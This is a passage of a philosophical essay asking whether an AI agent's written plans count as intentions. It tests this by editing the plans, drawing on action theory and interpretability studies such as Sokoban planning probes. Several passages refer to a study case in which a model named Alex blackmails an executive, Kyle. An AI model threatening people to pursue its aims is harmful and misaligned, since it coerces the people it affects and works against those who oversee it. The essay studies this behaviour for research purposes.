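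A forecast can also control behaviour. Suppose researchers insert "In cases like this, the assistant usually books Monday", and the model books Monday because that is the most likely continuation. Most philosophers would call the sentence a self-fulfilling prediction. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), David Velleman holds that intentions are themselves expectations that tend to produce the expected action, and that people form them mainly by reasoning about what to do. On his view, the inserted forecast falls short of being an intention less because it is a forecast than because the model didn't reach it by such reasoning.

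### The wrong route

Davidson's climber, like the man whose nerves make him shake, brings about what he wants but does not do so intentionally. He is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that he loses his grip.

Something similar could happen to the booking model. Suppose it plans to leave the final choice to the visitor, but explains the plan at such length that it reaches its token limit. The software ends the run and asks her to choose a flight herself. If researchers replace the plan with a short one to book Sunday, the model books Sunday. Control could be 1 by the formula, even though the first plan led to the planned outcome only because it was long. Testing a shorter paraphrase of that plan would reveal this.

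Copying is a subtler way for a written plan to control an action without intention. The model might fill in the date with whichever day appeared last in the trace, regardless of what the sentence meant. To check, researchers could insert "I will not book the Monday flight". If the model then booked Monday, it would be responding to the word "Monday" rather than to the plan.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, some philosophers think it is hopeless to try to say in general what makes a route the right one. Others try to do so by appealing to guidance, which also occurs in processes that aren't intentional.

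An intention can control a movement that is not the agent's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes someone who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a chosen path. Both arms go where she intends, but only the movement of the right arm is her action. Alfred Mele suggested that an intention must trigger and sustain an action directly, without first producing some other action that does so. The entry objects that ordinary arm movements may fail this condition, because muscle contractions come first and might count as actions themselves. The condition raises the same problem for an AI agent, which usually writes more reasoning, runs a search and fills in a form between its plan and the booking.

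A more useful check is whether the agent corrects for obstacles. Suppose the airline's website rejects the booking because the passport number is missing. A model guided by its plan should look up the number and try again. In the token-limit case, the visitor gets to choose only because the software happens to prompt her. If the software closed instead, the model would do nothing to give her the choice. This check won't satisfy every philosopher, since a thermostat also corrects for disturbances, but it would rule out many accidental successes.

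### Good reasons to ignore a new plan

Suppose researchers change the model's plan to a Monday flight, but the model books a Sunday one because a strike has grounded all Monday flights. This doesn't count against the necessary condition, which applies only when other things are equal, though it is hard to find cases where they are.

Bratman's criticism of Davidson suggests looking at choices that reasons leave open. Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two options when they know that neither is better. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay. It takes an intention to settle such a choice.

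The fairest test of the booking model might therefore use two Sunday flights that leave ten minutes apart and cost the same. The model would have no good reason to reject either plan, so ignoring the new one would be strong evidence against control. But control here might not extend to serious choices. A plan to threaten Kyle with exposure and a plan to send him a business case are not equally good options, and the model's training may strongly favour one of them.

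A model might also ignore a new plan because it can tell it didn't write that plan. A person would disregard a forged entry in her diary, but her real entries could still guide her. Napa and colleagues found that models were poor at noticing edits to their traces. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal representations and distinguish them from raw text. In that study, researchers put representations of known concepts into models' activations, and the models sometimes noticed and correctly named the concepts.

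The booking model has no record of its old plan after an edit, but it could in principle detect a mismatch between a Monday plan and its activations' early leaning towards Sunday.

That would explain a low control score, but it wouldn't support the claim that the written plan was the intention. If an early leaning is strong enough to make the model act against its written plan, the leaning is a better candidate for the intention.

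### Backups

Suppose a pilot has a co-pilot who would correct her if she turned the wrong way. The plane would end up on the same heading whatever she decided, but she is still the one steering.

A plan can have a backup too. Suppose the visitor has saved a preference for always being home before Monday. The booking model writes a Sunday plan and books Sunday. When researchers change the plan to Monday, the model follows the saved preference and books Sunday anyway. The natural next step is to remove the preference and repeat the experiment. These are invented figures for how often the model books Sunday.

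| | Sunday plan | Monday plan | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the saved preference | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Without the saved preference | 95% | 15% | 0.80 |

The plan can control the booking when the preference is absent, but this doesn't show which of the two produced the booking in the original run. Either could have produced it, with the other as a backup. Both explanations predict the same figures in all four cells, so no experiment that changes only the plan and the preference can distinguish them. Researchers would have to look at how the model computed the booking, for example by editing its activations partway through.

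I think this is the strongest counterexample to necessity. A defender can say that a plan must control the action once researchers have removed any backups, but that weakens the original condition, which holds everything except the plan fixed.

### Plans without words

An agent can also have plans that never appear in text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and writes nothing. It has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves, and nobody gave it an explicit model of how the game works.

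The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activations: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate, as they would if the agent were using the time to plan.

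Reading a state doesn't show that a system relies on it, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, so Bush and colleagues also steered the activations. For each square they wanted to change, they added the direction that a probe associated with an answer such as "down" or "never".

They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They edited the squares on the short route towards "never" and added a single arrow at the start of the long route. In half of the puzzles the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

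| Layer edited | Agent's route: plan edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. Each figure averages five edits, and the reported spread implies that at least one random edit to the agent's route in layer 3 succeeded in roughly 70% of puzzles or more. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in layer 3, where the random edits almost never worked.

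Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the edits kept pushing the agent away from the short route throughout the puzzle. This is a weaker test of a lasting plan than replacing one sentence and letting a model continue. But the researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest.

The study shows that internal plans can guide behaviour without any text. A language model's trace might only report such a plan, like the visitor's letter to her sister. But the study doesn't directly refute the claim that a stated plan must control an action to be an intention, because this agent states nothing.

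There is some evidence that language models also plan internally. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) steered models' activations at the end of one line of a poem, which changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. They report this kind of planning in models with as few as a billion parameters. But choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is much easier than planning a trip, so we can't infer that models hold long plans internally in the same way.

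### Otto's notebook

Even if a plan can be entirely internal, an intention may not always have to be. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some mental states can extend outside the head. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga goes to the same exhibition but remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

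Clark and Chalmers count the address in Otto's notebook as one of his beliefs, but they don't say this about every piece of paper. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the address down because he accepted it at the time, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure this last condition is necessary. The husband's shopping list fails several of these conditions.

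A model's trace meets the first two conditions well, since it is in the model's input at every step. It meets the trust condition less well, because models sometimes override its contents. The last condition raises a problem for experiments that replace the plan. The model wrote the original plan after its own reasoning, but someone else wrote or chose the replacement, so the replacement might not count as the model's intention even if the model follows it perfectly.

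I don't think this makes the experiment useless. If somebody changed "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook, he would go to the wrong street. Although he had never accepted the false entry, his mistake would show how he normally uses the notebook. In the same way, the effect of a replacement plan can be evidence about the role of the original.

Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close connection to a mental process doesn't make something part of that process. This is a serious objection to using control alone as a test of intention, because control measures only the connection. But the objection is harder to apply to a model than to Otto. Otto has a memory apart from the notebook, though a poor one, whereas between steps a standard language model carries only the text and results computed from it. Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns a belief, so we would need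 a further argument that a notebook can also contain an intention. The entry "Go to the museum on Sunday" might count as one if it did for Otto everything that Inga's intention does for her.

### What Williams requires

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for states like this inside language models. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, he compares two kinds of internal representation with five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. He discusses the properties in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast:

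- Directive function: an intention to put beer in the fridge aims to change what is in the fridge, whereas a belief aims to fit what is already there.
- Distality: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Abstraction: a dancer can intend an exact movement, and someone else can intend just to get a well-paid job.
- Commitment: an intention settles what to do and resists reconsideration, as on Bratman's account.
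- Planning: an intention shapes further decisions, again as Bratman describes.

Williams considers two kinds of representation. The first is a "function vector", which Eric Todd and colleagues found by giving models examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. They took the vector for opposites from the model's activations, and when they added it while the model processed the single word "common", the model answered "rare". The second kind comes from Anthropic's research on how its model Claude writes rhymes. When Claude continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it wrote the second line. That representation affected both the last word of the line and the words before it.

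Williams finds that both kinds show a range of distality and abstraction, and he thinks the case for planning is fairly strong. He finds that they differ most from human intentions in commitment. He also doubts that we should always expect a yes-or-no answer, since a state might have only some of the properties.

Causing an output may not be enough to give a representation a directive function, because the representation might not be there *in order* to cause that output. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but on one common account, only pumping is its function, because hearts persisted through evolution by pumping. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict existing text. A representation that helps it predict might later steer what it writes, but only as a side effect. Written plans may be more likely to have a directive function in models trained by reinforcement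 learning, because training can reward a model for plans that led to successful actions. Guiding action would then be part of the plans' function. But training might also reward plans that merely accompany success, so researchers would still need to test whether the plans control anything.

### Anscombe and the interpretationists

Anscombe rejects the assumption behind the cases so far, that an intention is a state that causes an action. On her view, an intention shapes an action somewhat as a statue's form makes it a statue, without moving the bronze. On Michael Thompson's related view, someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little progress she has made. The visitor who intends to fly on Sunday would then be at an early stage of flying home, and the booking model's plan would be an early stage of the booking.

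If so, replacing the plan interrupts one action and perhaps starts another, rather than changing a cause whose effect then follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two difficulties for this view. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no steps beforehand. And someone can intend to walk home by the shortest route after she has taken a wrong turn, when she is no longer in the process of doing so.

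An Anscombean could still learn something from experiments that edit a model's plan. She would ask whether each step belongs to one larger action, as when the model searches for flights *because* it is booking one. If researchers changed the plan after the search, she could check whether the later steps still made sense together. But she wouldn't accept that the control score measures how far the intention produced the action. No result from these experiments could persuade her, because she disagrees about what kind of thing an intention is.

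Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, also doubt that editing one sentence can settle whether a model has an intention, but for a different reason. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if these states best explain its complex behavior. Its particular internal states are not directly relevant. Suppose Model 2 gets the visitor home on Sunday however her plans change, by train if the flights are full. An interpretationist could say that it intends to get her home on Sunday, even though its written plan has almost no control over what it does. Model 1 books whatever day its plan names, so it may have no steady aim about the day.

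This is compatible with the necessary condition, which concerns only the written plan. Interpretationists also have reason to value these experiments, since the edited runs give them more behaviour to interpret. But they would want runs with many different requests and obstacles, not only different plans.

Goldstein and Levinstein require two things for a system to have beliefs, desires and intentions: internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have the representations, but they leave the question of dispositions open. They see instability as the greatest threat, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies, that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might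 explain all the varied outputs. The first reply suits a test of written plans, which examines one situation at a time. The second would make such plans poor evidence of what the model wants, because the model would often write things it didn't believe.

They also note that programming agents often write a plan in bullet points and then follow it. But this is evidence only that the actions match the plan, and Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from long plans.

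Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists, who require internal states with the right causal role, because researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compare an agent's moves on a grid with the best possible ones and analyse its internal representations. They point out that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

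### A stronger test

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general method for identifying mental states in a model. Researchers list the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and classify a candidate state as one of the three if it satisfies exactly one list. This requirement may be too strict for plans, since on Velleman's view an intention is also a belief. But the hard cases suggest which functions to check besides control over the planned action.

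Suppose researchers change the booking model's plan from Sunday evening to Monday morning. The visitor now needs a hotel room for Sunday night, although the new plan doesn't mention one. If the model books the room, the plan has changed the model's choice of means, and copying the word "Monday" can't explain this. The new plan should also rule out incompatible options, so the model should decline an invitation to a Sunday dinner near her home. The model should keep to the plan after a distraction, so if she first asks for help with ten unrelated emails, it should still book the Monday flight afterwards. It should change the plan for a good reason, such as the airline cancelling the flight, but not for a trivial one, such as another flight costing a pound less.

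Researchers can score the first two parts in the same way as control. For the hotel, the score is

P(books Sunday night | do(Monday plan)) − P(books Sunday night | do(Sunday plan))

To test the effect of distraction, researchers can compare how much the plan controls what the model does with and without the ten emails. To test how the model responds to reasons, they need to measure how often it abandons the plan for a good reason and how often for a trivial one, because a model that always abandons the plan and a model that never does would both fail.

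This test handles several of the hard cases. A configuration file that only sets the class of ticket won't find a hotel or respond to a strike. A model that reached the planned result by accident is unlikely to have also arranged the right means. The test can also help with backups. If the model reserves a room for Sunday night before the saved preference leads it to book Sunday, the Monday plan has clearly had some influence.

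The test doesn't show where the intention is. An obedient assistant could pass every part after reading an order, just as the visitor could if her husband told her to fly on Monday. That would be good evidence that the assistant intended to book Monday, but the intention might be an internal state that the order produced rather than the order itself. The test is also too demanding for spur-of-the-moment actions, which need no preparations such as booking a hotel room and leave no time for distraction.

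Researchers have tried pieces of this test, mostly on internal plans or on sentences that weren't plans.

| Part | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the means | Steering a rhyme changed the words before it; the Sokoban agent completed the new route | A written plan that leaves the means open |
| Rules out incompatible options | The Sokoban agent avoided the short route | A new plan that excludes an option by itself |
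| Survives distraction | Alex often blackmailed Kyle despite inserted doubts | Unrelated work between a replaced plan and the action |
| Yields to good reasons | Resampled doubts sometimes stopped the blackmail | Good and trivial reasons compared under the same plan |

The Sokoban result is particularly weak evidence about incompatible options because the researchers directly and repeatedly told the network that it would never use the short route. A better experiment would be to add only the arrow at the start of the long route and check whether the agent's plan for the short one disappeared. Because of Williams's doubts about commitment, the parts about incompatible options and distraction are the most important to test in language models.

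The blackmail results are hard to interpret because the researchers left the original plan in place, along with the emails that supported it. Researchers could instead replace the threat with a plan to send Kyle a business case, give Alex routine emails to answer, and then tell it either that Kyle has already rejected such a proposal or that he prefers short messages. If the plan works as an intention, Alex should change it after learning of the rejection but keep it after learning that Kyle prefers short messages.
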